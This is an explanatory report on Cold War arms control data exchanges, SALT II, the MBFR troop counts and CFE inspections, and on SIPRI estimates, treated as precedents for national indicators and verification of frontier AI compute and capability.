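# Arms control data exchanges and SIPRI registers as precedents for AI indicators

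## What military data exchanges are, and why they are compared with AI indicators

In a military data exchange, states give each other figures on their own armed forces in an agreed format and on an agreed date. The United States and the Soviet Union exchanged figures on nuclear missiles in the 1970s, and European and North American states have exchanged data on tanks, aircraft and troops since the end of the Cold War. Research institutes and intelligence agencies also publish military figures, often without help from the states they describe. Researchers now look to both kinds of data as precedents for AI indicators, which are published figures for how much frontier AI capability, or how much of the means to build it, a country has. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day and the computing facilities that train and run them.

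These numbers all address the same problem, which is that two rivals want to know each other's strength but cannot simply ask. A weak state may exaggerate its strength so that enemies leave it alone, and a strong one may understate its strength so that its rival builds fewer weapons in response. Either may also keep accurate figures secret because an enemy could use a list of missile locations to choose targets.

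The "missile gap" of the late 1950s is the standard example of a country acting on a false picture of its rival's weapons. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about his country's missile production, and American politicians warned that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead. By late 1961 American satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had only a handful of intercontinental missiles ready to fire, but the United States had already sped up its own missile programmes.

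This can happen without anyone lying. Suppose two countries own 100 tanks each, each wants only to match the other, and each overestimates the other's force by 20 per cent. The first country estimates that the second has 120 tanks, and builds up to 120. The second estimates that the first now has 144, and builds up to 144. After two turns each, they own 173 and 207 tanks, although neither ever wanted an advantage. This example is simplified, because real governments have budgets and correct some of their mistakes. But accurate figures would have kept both countries at 100 tanks, provided that both believed them.

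The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman see a trade-off between transparency and security as a main cause of failed arms control, and *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies their argument to AI. The access that would prove a state is keeping its word also exposes information that would help an enemy. If the exposure is too great, a state may prefer an arms race. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes two episodes that fit this account. Soviet objections to foreign inspectors held up arms control agreements during the Cold War, and in the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the treaty banning biological weapons because it feared they would expose trade secrets.

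### Declarations, checks and outside estimates

A *declaration* is a figure that a state reports about itself to other states or to an international body. Under the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), for instance, each party told the others how many battle tanks it had between the Atlantic and the Urals. In a *data exchange*, states agree to hand over declarations in a fixed format on a fixed date, as they do each year under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military openness. A *register* is a standing public record of items or transfers. In the United Nations Register of Conventional Arms, governments list the tanks, combat aircraft, warships and other major weapons they exported and imported.

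*Verification* means the procedures others use to test whether a declaration is true. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, tests declarations for both correctness and completeness. If a state declares 100 tanks in three depots, inspectors can establish correctness by visiting the depots and counting the tanks. They cannot establish completeness this way, because visits to those three depots cannot show that no fourth exists.

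To check that declarations are complete, states have relied on *national technical means*, their own satellites and other remote sensors. American satellites could count Soviet missile silos in the 1970s because silos are large, fixed and visible from above. Items that satellites cannot see require *on-site inspection*, in which foreign inspectors count or examine declared items where they are kept. Inspectors under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which banned a whole class of American and Soviet missiles, had equipment that distinguished types of missile by the neutrons they gave off. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that such methods all rest on physical measurements that trained experts can confirm for themselves against an objective standard.

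A right to inspect may go unused. The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for "challenge inspections" of suspect sites, but none had taken place by 2021.

A *confidence-building measure* is an agreed step that makes military forces more visible without limiting them. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, for example, European states agreed to notify each other in advance of manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops, but they could still hold as many manoeuvres as they liked.

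The remaining terms cover figures that the state described did not supply. An *independent estimate* comes from a body that is neither that state nor its rival. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which has tracked armaments since the 1960s, is the leading producer of such estimates. SIPRI's *Sources and methods* estimates China's military spending at about 1.4 times the official defence budget for most recent years. A *unilateral assessment* is a figure that one government publishes about another without the other's agreement, as the US Department of Defense does every year in its report on China's armed forces.

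### Who produces the figure, and who can check it

These instruments are better classified by who produces the numbers and who can check them than by their legal form. The producer determines the likely direction of bias, since a state describing itself and a ministry describing its enemy have different reasons to distort the figures. The bias can also grow larger without being noticed if few outsiders can check the numbers. The table classifies nine cases by these two criteria, beginning with two Cold War negotiations: the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union, and the talks in Vienna between NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact on reducing troops in central Europe.

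| Case | Who produces the figure | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| SALT and the Vienna force-reduction talks | The two sides, about themselves and about each other | Each side, with its own satellites and other intelligence |
| CFE Treaty | Each party, about itself | The other parties, by on-site inspection |
| Vienna Document | Each participating state, about itself | The other participants, by a limited number of visits |
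| UN arms register and military spending reports | Governments that choose to report | No inspectors; readers can compare exporters' entries with importers' |
| SIPRI's estimate of Chinese military spending | An independent institute | Readers who follow the method back to Chinese documents |
| SIPRI's trend-indicator value, a common unit for dissimilar weapons | An independent institute | Readers, as far as the published method and lists of deliveries allow |
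| Nuclear arsenals | Nuclear states under treaty; outside researchers | Treaty partners, by inspection; for outside estimates, readers who trace the sources |
| The Pentagon's annual report on China | One government, about a rival | Few outsiders, since much of the evidence is secret |
| Weapon counts and assessments of military capability | Research institutes and defence ministries | Many readers for the counts; for the judgement of fighting power, perhaps only a war |

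A CFE inspector checks the equipment itself, by counting tanks in a depot. A reader of SIPRI's figures can only check the calculation, by redoing it from the same budget documents. SIPRI generally treats national data as accurate until it has convincing information to the contrary, and it prints no figure for a country that releases no official data. An estimate can therefore be fully open about its method and still be wrong because the government supplied a false number. However, any member of the public can check SIPRI's calculation, while only treaty parties may inspect a depot.

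### What an AI indicator might report

A national AI indicator could report the number of advanced chips in a country, the size and location of its data centres, the largest training runs (the long computations that produce a model), the performance of the finished models, or company and government spending on all of this. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists three things governments might want to verify: where AI compute (the processing capacity used for AI) is located, whether a known data centre is carrying out a large training run, and whether the results of model tests are authentic.

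Some figures of this sort already exist. The research group Epoch AI uses customs records to make independent estimates of where AI chips end up. Its *Geopolitics of AI* reports that about 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including the chips China makes itself. In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, offered a very loose unilateral assessment, judging China to be "probably many years behind" in chips (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He gave no number that anyone could test, and he was defending his government's limits on selling chips to China, a policy that looks better the further behind China is.

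Governments want better figures than these partly because AI developers now share less of their work. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), which draws on role-played games about AI competition, says that by 2024 AI research had gone from very open to much more secretive, and that people with only public information were likely to have a flawed picture of it. It proposes compulsory transparency, even if only towards officials, so that states can form their own technical view instead of relying on companies that lobby them. The EU, the United States and China have all introduced requirements for developers to report on their own systems, but the United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) says such self-reporting is no substitute for outside oversight. Arms control has long had the same problem with states, whose declarations also need to be verified.

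The other motive is uncertainty about a rival's strength, as in the missile gap. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes AI as a technology that "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", so governments are likely to disagree about how it shifts the balance of power. A shared figure might narrow that disagreement, but some governments might not welcome it. At the workshop behind *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), participants said that countries with weaker technology may expect openness to hurt them more than others, and that offers of shared data would do little to attract the United States and China, which already have plenty.

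China and the United States discussed AI in their economic and trade consultations for the first time in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). They then agreed to "exchange views" on AI's risks and benefits and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that, before the November round, Bessent expected an exchange of best practices for testing models. None of these announcements includes an agreement to exchange figures on chips, compute or spending.

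Researchers have gone further than diplomats. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) drew on past cooperation and asked how broad goals for AI could become concrete claims that another country can check. Views on how much can be checked seem to differ sharply, largely because they concern different things. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes, mainly for data centres, that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative new technology, some with existing hardware and others after heavy investment. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* is more pessimistic about whether anyone can tell what a model will do before harm occurs, and says that AI has nothing like the neutron detector.

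### Inputs and capability

Military analysts have long made a similar distinction between measures of input and measures of capability. An input measure records the resources that go in, such as money or chips, while a capability measure records what those resources make possible. SIPRI states that military expenditure, its best-known series, is an input measure with no direct relation to military capability or security. The series is meant to show the scale of the resources that armed forces absorb.

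The definition of military spending shows why the relation is so loose. SIPRI's total includes soldiers' pay and pensions, the upkeep of bases, research, and weapons purchases. Two countries can spend the same sum while one pays generous pensions and the other buys submarines. Research spending may not produce a weapon for fifteen years, if it ever does. SIPRI also converts currencies into dollars at market exchange rates, which do not always reflect what the money buys at home, so a country with low wages can field more soldiers for each dollar in the table.

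Counting weapons instead of money removes some of these difficulties because it records the equipment itself, but it still doesn't measure military capability. A thousand tanks with trained crews, fuel and spare parts are a more capable force than a thousand tanks without them, yet the two look identical in a declaration and nearly identical in a satellite photograph.

Frontier AI has a similar chain. Money buys chips, a training run on chips in a data centre produces a model, and people use the model. Two developers with equal compute can produce unequal models if one has better methods, so a chip count measures inputs, as a defence budget does. When counting chips, analysts often convert different types into "H100-equivalents", named after a widely used Nvidia chip. Scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests for models, come closer to measuring capability, but they also don't measure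 what a country can do with the model.

In both fields, the early links in the chain from inputs to capability are mostly easier to count. Satellites can photograph silos and data centres, which are large and stay in place, but they reveal little about the skill of a missile crew or a research team. Rivals tend to be most interested in capability, and input figures can still provide information about it if readers use them with care. SIPRI advises following one country's spending over time, because a sudden change may be a sign of a change in military output. It also advises caution about close comparisons between countries, although rivals usually want the figures for that purpose.

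## The disputed counts of the SALT and Vienna force-reduction talks

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their nuclear missiles before they had exchanged figures on them. In the first round of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), which ended with two agreements in May 1972, the American delegation supplied the numbers for both sides. At a 1994 conference, transcribed in Savranskaya and Welch's *SALT II and the Growth of Mistrust*, the longtime Soviet ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, said that Soviet negotiators waited for the Americans to offer a figure for the Soviet arsenal and then accepted or rejected it, sometimes adding or subtracting a little. He said that "all the numbers were American," as were the names of the missiles.

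Soviet secrecy applied to Soviet diplomats too. Dobrynin recalled that the General Staff kept nuclear planning to itself, and that he and his colleagues in the Foreign Ministry learned what they knew about nuclear war from American sources. They had little information of their own to compare with American figures.

SALT I could work this way because its limit on offensive missiles was a freeze. According to *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, the Interim Agreement held strategic ballistic missiles at their 1972 levels for five years and prohibited new silos for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). Checking a freeze on silos mainly means watching for new construction, which an analyst could still spot after miscounting the existing silos by fifty.

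SALT II, which began in November 1972, aimed at equal ceilings. Ralph Earle, who eventually led the American delegation, recalled in the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training's *Ambassador Ralph Earle, II* (1998) that his instructions called for both sides to have the same total of ICBM launchers, submarine missile launchers and heavy bombers. Under an equal ceiling, the side that starts higher has to dismantle more, so each side needs to know what the other admits to having.

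The two governments therefore attached an agreed data base to the treaty and updated it with separate declarations on the day of signature, 18 June 1979. The Federation of American Scientists' copy of the treaty documents (1979) gives these declared figures:

| Declared on 18 June 1979 | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | 1,054 | 1,398 |
| of which for missiles with several independently aimed warheads | 550 | 608 |
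| Submarine missile launchers | 656 | 950 |
| of which for missiles with several independently aimed warheads | 496 | 144 |
| Heavy bombers | 573 | 156 |
| Total launchers and bombers | 2,283 | 2,504 |

The SALT II treaty set a ceiling of 2,400 launchers and bombers, falling to 2,250 at the end of 1981. Based on the numbers each side declared, the Soviet Union would have had to give up 254 to meet the lower ceiling, and the United States 33. The US Senate never voted on the treaty because President Carter asked it to set the treaty aside after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Earle said in 1991, however, that both sides were still basically keeping to its main restraints.

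Dobrynin also claimed that the Russians had never mentioned a figure for their own nuclear arms. The 1979 declaration shows that he was exaggerating. The Americans learned little from the Soviet figures that they had not already learned from their satellites, but handing them over was still a considerable break with Soviet habit. Accounts of the talks often quote Vladimir Semenov, the chief Soviet negotiator, as saying that the handover had repealed four hundred years of Russian history.

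### Why launchers could be counted from space

Both treaties limited launchers, the silos and submarine tubes from which missiles are fired, rather than missiles. Satellites could not find a spare missile stored in a shed, but they could easily count silos, and missile submarines spent a long time in shipyards that the other side already watched. Each government could compare the other's declaration with its own photographs and would probably have noticed a large false entry.

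Warheads were harder to count, because a photograph of a closed silo does not reveal whether the missile inside carries one warhead or several. The negotiators therefore agreed on a counting rule, which sets which items count and as how many. If a side had tested a type of missile with several independently aimed warheads, every launcher of the type that held it counted as a multiple-warhead launcher, whatever was inside. The rule could overstate a side's force, but it based the count on flight tests, which the other side could observe, rather than on the contents of each silo. Such rules filled the Agreed Statements and Common Understandings that, as the National Academies' reprint of the treaty notes, accompanied the main text.

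Flight tests were useful evidence only if the other side could read the missile's signals, so Earle's instructions included a ban on encrypting test data where this would impede verification. Only later nuclear treaties, such as New START, let inspectors look at the missiles themselves.

American and Soviet negotiators in the SALT II talks disagreed over whether the Soviet Backfire had the range to count as a heavy bomber, and they left it out of the count. Brezhnev instead gave Carter a written statement that production would not exceed 30 a year, and Carter replied that the United States was entering the agreement on the basis of that commitment.

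Even with these advantages, the work took more than six years. Earle described formal meetings at which one delegation read a statement on ICBMs and the other read one on cruise missiles. He also remembered telling Semenov that Washington accepted a Soviet paragraph, after which Semenov still read out his prepared argument for accepting it. The Americans proposed a separate panel on definitions, but the Soviet side would not take part, so the drafting group had to settle the definitions along with everything else.

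### Counting soldiers in central Europe

In October 1973, NATO and the Warsaw Pact opened the talks on Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions (MBFR) in Vienna to negotiate cuts in the troops they kept in West Germany, the Low Countries, East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia. The Heritage Foundation's *Mutual Balance Force Reduction in Europe* says the Soviet delegation objected to the word "balanced" because NATO used it to mean that the larger force should make the larger cut. NATO also pointed out that American reinforcements would have to cross the Atlantic, while Soviet ones would come from nearby. The Soviet Union denied that there was an imbalance and asked for "equal security". Earle also heard that phrase throughout SALT and said nobody on his side could define it.

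NATO wanted both alliances to come down to a common ceiling of about 700,000 ground troops. The Warsaw Pact first proposed roughly equal cuts, which would have preserved the existing ratio. In June 1976 it presented its own troop figures for the first time, reporting about 805,000 ground troops, or 987,000 with air forces. A briefing by the CIA (1976) two months later put the Pact's ground troops at 950,000 and NATO's at 790,000.

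The difference of 145,000 men was about 15 per cent of the American estimate, and nearly the whole negotiation depended on it. The Pact had 160,000 more troops than NATO on the American figures, but only 15,000 more on its own figures. To reach 700,000, NATO would have had to withdraw 90,000 soldiers either way. The Pact would have had to withdraw 250,000 if the CIA was right, but only 105,000 if its own declaration was right. Accepting NATO's number would therefore have committed the Pact to cutting 145,000 more men.

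One possible innocent explanation for the gap is that the two sides disagreed over who counted as a soldier. Eastern delegates argued that their armies used men in uniform for construction and other work that civilians did in the West, and that these men should be left out of the comparison. Police-like units are a less likely cause, because the Americans had already excluded them. The CIA (1973) noted that its MBFR estimates did not include internal security personnel, and NATO (1977) excluded paramilitary forces in the data rules it drew up for its own working group.

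The Western estimates may also have been wrong. Satellites can locate barracks but cannot count the men inside, so analysts had to identify units and estimate how many men each contained. The CIA's 1976 briefing listed 58 Pact divisions in the area. An error of 1,000 men per division would have shifted the total by 58,000, or two-fifths of the disputed gap. American analysts were also still revising their figures. In 1973 the CIA raised its estimate of Pact air personnel after taking better account of rear services, which needed more staff than most people had believed. A joint memorandum from the CIA (1974) and the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency raised the count of Pact tanks in the area from 15,500 to 16,000, with the whole increase in Soviet tanks. The two agencies planned to revise the figures every three months.

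Many Western officials suspected that the Pact was simply understating its strength. They asked for figures broken down by unit, which would have shown where the two counts differed, but the Eastern delegations resisted giving that much detail. Without on-site inspections, neither side could prove its case. NATO governments were also reticent about their own forces. In 1978 a member of the British parliament asked how many tanks each side had added in the area since the talks began. According to Hansard, the defence secretary, Fred Mulley, estimated that the Warsaw Pact had added about 1,000, but said it was not usual practice to publish details of NATO's strength.

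### Whether the figures had to come first

For years, NATO's negotiators held that the two sides must agree on existing troop numbers before either withdrew any. The size of each cut depended on the starting count, so a side that had understated its forces could make the required cut and still have too many troops. Suppose the Pact had 950,000 troops, declared 805,000 and withdrew 105,000. It would reach the ceiling of 700,000 on paper but still have 845,000 troops, and an inspector who counted only the departing troops would not detect the excess.

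The Eastern side replied that it had already given its figures, and that endless questions about them were a way of avoiding reductions. After accepting the idea of a common ceiling in 1978, it could argue more convincingly that only the final number mattered, since both sides were to finish at the same level. The Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, made a similar case in January 1989. He said that initial data were important, but that "figures should not become an obstacle to politics", and that long discussions of weapon categories and methods of counting troops could clog up the talks.

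The Eastern argument is sound only if somebody can check the final troop level. Counting the soldiers who remain is at least as hard as counting the original force, and it needs inspectors. In December 1985, NATO dropped its demand for agreed data before a small first withdrawal of American and Soviet troops and asked for about 30 inspections a year instead. The Warsaw Pact rejected the inspections as excessive.

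The dispute over data therefore cannot be the whole reason that the talks ended in February 1989 without a treaty. According to the Los Angeles Times' *East Bloc Reveals Troop Strength Data*, it did stall them for most of their 15 years. But when NATO set the data question aside, the parties were no closer to agreeing on verification. Neither alliance was in a great hurry either. Western governments had entered the talks partly to head off demands in the US Congress to withdraw American troops unilaterally, and talks without a result served that purpose well enough. Both alliances eventually abandoned the forum for new negotiations that covered Europe from the Atlantic to the Urals.

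### Two counts of the same tanks

Before the new talks opened, each alliance published a comparison of the forces in this larger area. NATO released *Conventional Forces in Europe: The Facts* in November 1988 and challenged the Warsaw Pact to reply. The Pact replied on 30 January 1989 with a full page of figures in the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. The London-based International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) had already published its own estimate, which the Los Angeles Times article *NATO Report Cites East Bloc Superiority* printed alongside NATO's.

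| Tank count | Warsaw Pact | NATO | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO, November 1988 | 51,500 | 16,424 | 3.1 to 1 |
| IISS, 1988–89 | 53,000 | 22,200 | 2.4 to 1 |
| Warsaw Pact, January 1989 | 59,470 | 30,690 | 1.9 to 1 |

The Warsaw Pact counted about 8,000 more of its own tanks than NATO did. But it also counted 14,266 more NATO tanks than NATO claimed to have, 87 per cent above NATO's figure, so its count showed a narrower ratio between the two sides than NATO's did.

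Two counting rules account for much of the disagreement. NATO counted only main battle tanks, while the Warsaw Pact also counted lighter tanks, which Western armies put in another category. NATO also left out land weapons in storage, saying that it could not count them on the Warsaw Pact side, although it knew how many tanks its own members had in storage.

A broader definition of a tank lowers the ratio even when it adds the same number to both sides. If the Pact's rules had added 7,970 tanks to each side, NATO's total would have been 24,394 and the ratio would have fallen from 3.1 to 2.4. The rest of the fall, from 2.4 to 1.9, comes from the further 6,296 tanks that the Pact attributed to NATO. The totals alone cannot show how many of those were light tanks, how many were in depots and how many did not exist.

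Counting rules also changed the artillery ratio. NATO counted artillery of 100 millimetres and above and found a Pact advantage of 3 to 1. The Pact counted from 75 millimetres, which added a class of gun that NATO had far more of, and found 1.25 to 1. For personnel, the rules determined which side was ahead. NATO excluded navies and air forces and counted 3.1 million Pact personnel to its own 2.2 million. The Pact included both, arguing that armed forces are "an integral organism", and counted 3.7 million for NATO and 3.6 million for itself. Including navies favoured NATO, which had about twice as many sailors in and around Europe.

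A Western military attaché in Moscow told the Los Angeles Times that it was too early to say whether the Pact had offered its numbers in good faith, but that its estimate of NATO was useful despite any errors because it showed how the Pact saw the balance. In the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Sees Massaging of Numbers in Warsaw Pact Data*, NATO's supreme commander, General John Galvin, rejected the Pact's claim of "rough parity" but welcomed a better understanding of each side's perspective. Air & Space Forces Magazine called the discrepancy a major obstacle that the negotiators had to deal with before they could discuss cuts.

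The negotiators avoided a repeat of the MBFR talks by leaving the rival totals unreconciled and first agreeing on what counted as a tank. In March 1990 the British minister William Waldegrave told Parliament that the parties would formally exchange data based on agreed definitions when they signed (Hansard, 1990). Under the resulting treaty on conventional forces, NATO's members declared 25,091 tanks that November, according to the Federation of American Scientists. This figure includes tanks that united Germany had inherited from the East.

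## The CFE Treaty: declared holdings checked by inspection

The 22 members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed the CFE Treaty on conventional forces in Paris on 19 November 1990. After the failed troop counts in Vienna, negotiators had turned to equipment, which is easier to define and count. They gave both alliances the same ceiling in five categories of equipment and capped each country at about a third of the combined total. The limits below come from the SIPRI study *Verification of the CFE Treaty* (Koulik and Kokoski, 1991). The first declared holdings come from a US On-Site Inspection Agency history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists.

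| Category | Ceiling for each alliance | Ceiling for any one country | NATO, declared November 1990 | Warsaw Pact, declared November 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 20,000 | 13,300 | 25,091 | 33,191 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 20,000 | 34,453 | 42,949 |
| Artillery | 20,000 | 13,700 | 20,620 | 26,953 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | 5,150 | 5,939 | 8,372 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | 1,500 | 1,736 | 1,701 |

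The limits applied between the Atlantic and the Urals, an area of more than six million square kilometres. The negotiators drew zones within it, with lower ceilings towards the centre, so that neither alliance could mass its forces close to the other. A separate limit covered the northern and southern flanks, including the Soviet military districts around Leningrad and in the Caucasus. Equipment east of the Urals fell outside the treaty, so no state had to declare it, show it to inspectors or destroy it.

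The treaty's definitions settled most of the arguments of 1988 and 1989. It defined a battle tank as a tracked armoured vehicle weighing at least 16.5 tonnes, with a gun of at least 75 millimetres that could rotate 360 degrees. Artillery had to have a calibre of at least 100 millimetres, as NATO had wanted. William Megill, a Canadian military adviser, said the negotiators chose that threshold with verification in mind, because inspectors could not look for every 81-millimetre piece. The treaty also listed the existing types by name, including 24 types of tank, and states supplied photographs of them.

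### Declarations by unit and place

Each state had to declare its holdings at signature, again 30 days after the treaty took effect, and then every 15 December. It had to list its units down to the brigade or regiment, with the location of each and the number of tanks, guns and other treaty-limited items it held. NATO had wanted the same detail for battalions, but the Warsaw Pact, whose armies ran their administration at regimental level, refused.

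Inspectors can't count 20,000 tanks across half a continent, but a small team can count one regiment's tanks in a day and compare the result with one line of the declaration. A government that falsified its national total would also have to falsify the lines for some regiments, and a visit to any of those regiments could expose it. NATO had asked for this kind of breakdown in the earlier troop talks and never got it.

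The number of visits a state had to accept depended on how many "objects of verification" it had. An object was, broadly, a regiment, brigade or air wing that held limited equipment, or a depot, repair unit, training establishment or airfield where such equipment was regularly present. The treaty's *Protocol on Inspection* (Federation of American Scientists) required each state to accept visits equal to 20 per cent of its objects in the first 120 days. The quota was then 10 per cent a year for three years while states destroyed their surplus, 20 per cent in the next 120 days, and 15 per cent a year after that. A small share of the visits could be challenge inspections of places the host had not declared, within an area of up to 65 square kilometres. The host could refuse these inspections, but not visits to declared sites.

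NATO had proposed a formula based on a country's area and the amount of equipment there. The Pact preferred to count units and sites, and the final rule was closer to the Pact's position. As a result, a state that listed fewer objects would receive fewer inspectors, even if it kept the same number of tanks.

### What inspectors did on a visit

A team of up to nine inspectors arrived at an agreed point of entry and, between one and 16 hours later, named the site it wanted to see. The hosts normally had nine hours to get the team there and could spend up to six of those hours preparing. When the team arrived, the hosts handed over a scale diagram showing the site's perimeter, main buildings and the area belonging to each object. The inspectors chose an object within half an hour and then heard a briefing on how much equipment was present and where it stood.

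In that briefing, the hosts had to explain any difference from the latest declaration. If tanks were missing, the hosts had to say where they were, and if more than 15 per cent were missing, the inspectors could go there next to check.

The inspectors then counted the equipment. They could enter any structure that normally held equipment of the listed types, take photographs, and measure items to settle doubtful cases. They had no right to enter buildings whose only doors were personnel doors no more than two metres wide. A tank cannot fit through such a door, so the rule protected offices and command posts without letting hosts hide tanks in them. Hosts could also cover sensitive items, but had to declare whether there was treaty-limited equipment underneath. If the two sides disagreed, they recorded an "ambiguity" in the inspection report, and their governments could take it to the Joint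 Consultative Group, a body in Vienna on which every party had a seat.

Koulik and Kokoski calculated the chance that random visits would find excess equipment. If a share *p* of one side's objects hold more equipment than they should, the chance that *n* visits find at least one of them is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Twenty visits have an 88 per cent chance if 10 per cent of objects hold excess equipment, and 200 visits have an 87 per cent chance if only 1 per cent do. NATO was entitled to about 300 visits to the Pact in the first 120 days, so it had a good chance of finding excess equipment even if only 1 per cent of objects held any.

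The formula works only if equipment is not moved and inspectors recognise an excess. It also covers only declared sites, so checking a suspected secret depot would require a challenge inspection, which the host could refuse. Koulik and Kokoski thought a large secret force unlikely. They reasoned that a state hiding an extra 10 per cent of its equipment at 1 per cent of its sites would have about ten times the permitted amount at each of them, which other means of observation would surely detect.

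### Three boundaries in the first exchange

The first exchange took place on 18 November 1990, the day before the signing, when delegates swapped data books in Vienna's Hofburg Palace. Within days, several Western governments suspected that the Soviet Union had left out a great deal. American officials told President George Bush that the gap was between 20,000 and 40,000 items.

The Soviet figures had certainly fallen fast, as a table on the Federation of American Scientists site shows.

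| Soviet holdings between the Atlantic and the Urals | 1 July 1988 | 1 August 1990 | 18 November 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 41,580 | 24,898 | 20,694 |
| Artillery | 42,400 | 18,300 | 13,828 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 57,800 | 32,320 | 29,348 |

Most of this equipment had crossed the treaty's eastern boundary. The Soviet Union later said it had withdrawn 16,460 tanks, 15,900 armoured combat vehicles and 25,000 artillery pieces beyond the Urals, more than 57,000 items in all. It also said it had destroyed, converted or exported more than 4,000 tanks. Together, the tanks withdrawn and those destroyed, converted or exported account for nearly all of the fall in tanks since 1988.

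The move was legal, since nobody had yet signed the treaty, and Soviet diplomats could attribute it to the army's withdrawal from Eastern Europe. But it spared Moscow the expense of destroying the equipment in front of inspectors. American officials had once expected the treaty to eliminate about 100,000 items, but by October 1990 they expected about 50,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *22 Nations Sign Pact to Slash Europe Arsenals*.

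There was also a dispute over which forces the treaty covered. The Soviet command had transferred three motor rifle divisions to coastal defence, under the navy, and argued that their equipment and that of its naval infantry did not count because naval forces lay outside the negotiations. It also classed the armoured personnel carriers of the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operated its land-based nuclear missiles, as internal security equipment, for which the treaty made an exception. Under these claims, the equipment could stay in Europe without counting towards the Soviet total. By February 1991, after Moscow had conceded some smaller items, the disputed equipment came to 5,457 pieces, including 933 tanks.

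General Bronislav Omelichev of the Soviet General Staff said that the coastal divisions were a response to NATO's superiority at sea and that the reorganisation had begun in 1987. That may have been the motive, but the other 21 signatories rejected the legal argument. A tank assigned to the navy could still drive inland and fight in a land war.

The remaining opening was the definition of an object of verification. In early October the Soviet negotiator Oleg Grinevsky had told other diplomats to expect about 1,600 Soviet objects at signature. Other forecasts ranged from 1,500 to more than 1,900, but the Soviet data listed only 895. Moscow said it had removed all treaty-limited equipment from its chemical and communications units, which took 360 objects off the list. It had emptied another 120 regiments and battalions in Eastern Europe and dropped 80 sites because of the withdrawals there.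 It had also merged some understrength regiments into single objects and cut the number of training vehicles at some sites below the declaration threshold.

Some of this would have happened in any army that was shrinking and coming home. But a communications unit loses little fighting power when it gives up a few armoured vehicles, and under this definition it also stopped receiving inspectors. Cutting the number of objects from 1,600 to 895 reduced the visits the Soviet Union had to accept in the first 120 days from 320 to 179. In each of the next three years, it would have to accept about 90 visits instead of 160. If 1 per cent of sites held excess equipment, the chance of finding some of it in a given year would fall from 80 per cent to 60 on Koulik and Kokoski's formula.

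### How the West noticed, and what it got wrong

Western governments had known about part of the move beforehand. American satellites had detected Soviet weapons rusting in the open in Siberia, and on 13 October the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, had sent the US secretary of state, James Baker, a letter listing equipment that had gone east. The drop in inspectable sites surprised them more. Diplomats found the naval transfers by reading the Soviet data books, which listed equipment by unit.

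The largest accusation was mostly wrong. In January 1991 American intelligence cut its estimate of the gap from 20,000–40,000 items to 2,000–3,000. One likely reason is that the earlier estimate was out of date. American officials had said it was based on surveillance from late November, but Koulik and Kokoski report that the data were older. Soviet holdings of tanks, artillery and armoured vehicles fell by 11,648 between 1 August and 18 November, so even an accurate count from early August would have been far too high by the day of the exchange.

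The treaty gave every state 90 days to correct its data, and the Soviet Union was one of several that needed to. Between November and February, Italy's declared tanks fell from 1,912 to 1,246 and Czechoslovakia's from 3,035 to 1,797, while the Soviet figure changed by 31. An American official said that Germany and several other European countries had also corrected "gross mistakes".

### Why Washington withheld ratification

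The dispute over the rules continued even as the one over the count faded. In December 1990 the chief American negotiator, James Woolsey, flew to Moscow, where Marshal Dmitry Yazov, the Soviet defence minister, refused to count the naval equipment. Woolsey replied that the United States would accept this "over my dead body". On 14 February 1991 the Soviet Union submitted corrected data that still left the equipment out, and Baker announced that day that Bush would not send the treaty to the Senate. When the new Soviet foreign minister asked Baker to reconsider in March, Baker answered that 22 countries had signed the treaty and only one had changed the rules.

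If the United States had accepted the Soviet reading, any state could have avoided a ceiling by reassigning a division to another service on paper. A few thousand vehicles would not have changed the balance in Europe much, but the same argument could have exempted many more. The United States also had leverage because the treaty could not take effect without ratification.

General Mikhail Moiseyev, chief of the Soviet General Staff, brought new proposals to Washington in May 1991, and the Soviet Union made two pledges on 14 June. In a legally binding statement, it agreed to cap the equipment in its naval infantry and coastal defence units and to make equal cuts elsewhere: 933 tanks, 1,725 armoured combat vehicles and 1,080 artillery pieces. It could carry out half of the cuts in tanks and artillery east of the Urals. After American lawyers pointed out that half of 933 is 466.5, the Soviet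 negotiators agreed to destroy 467 tanks in Europe.

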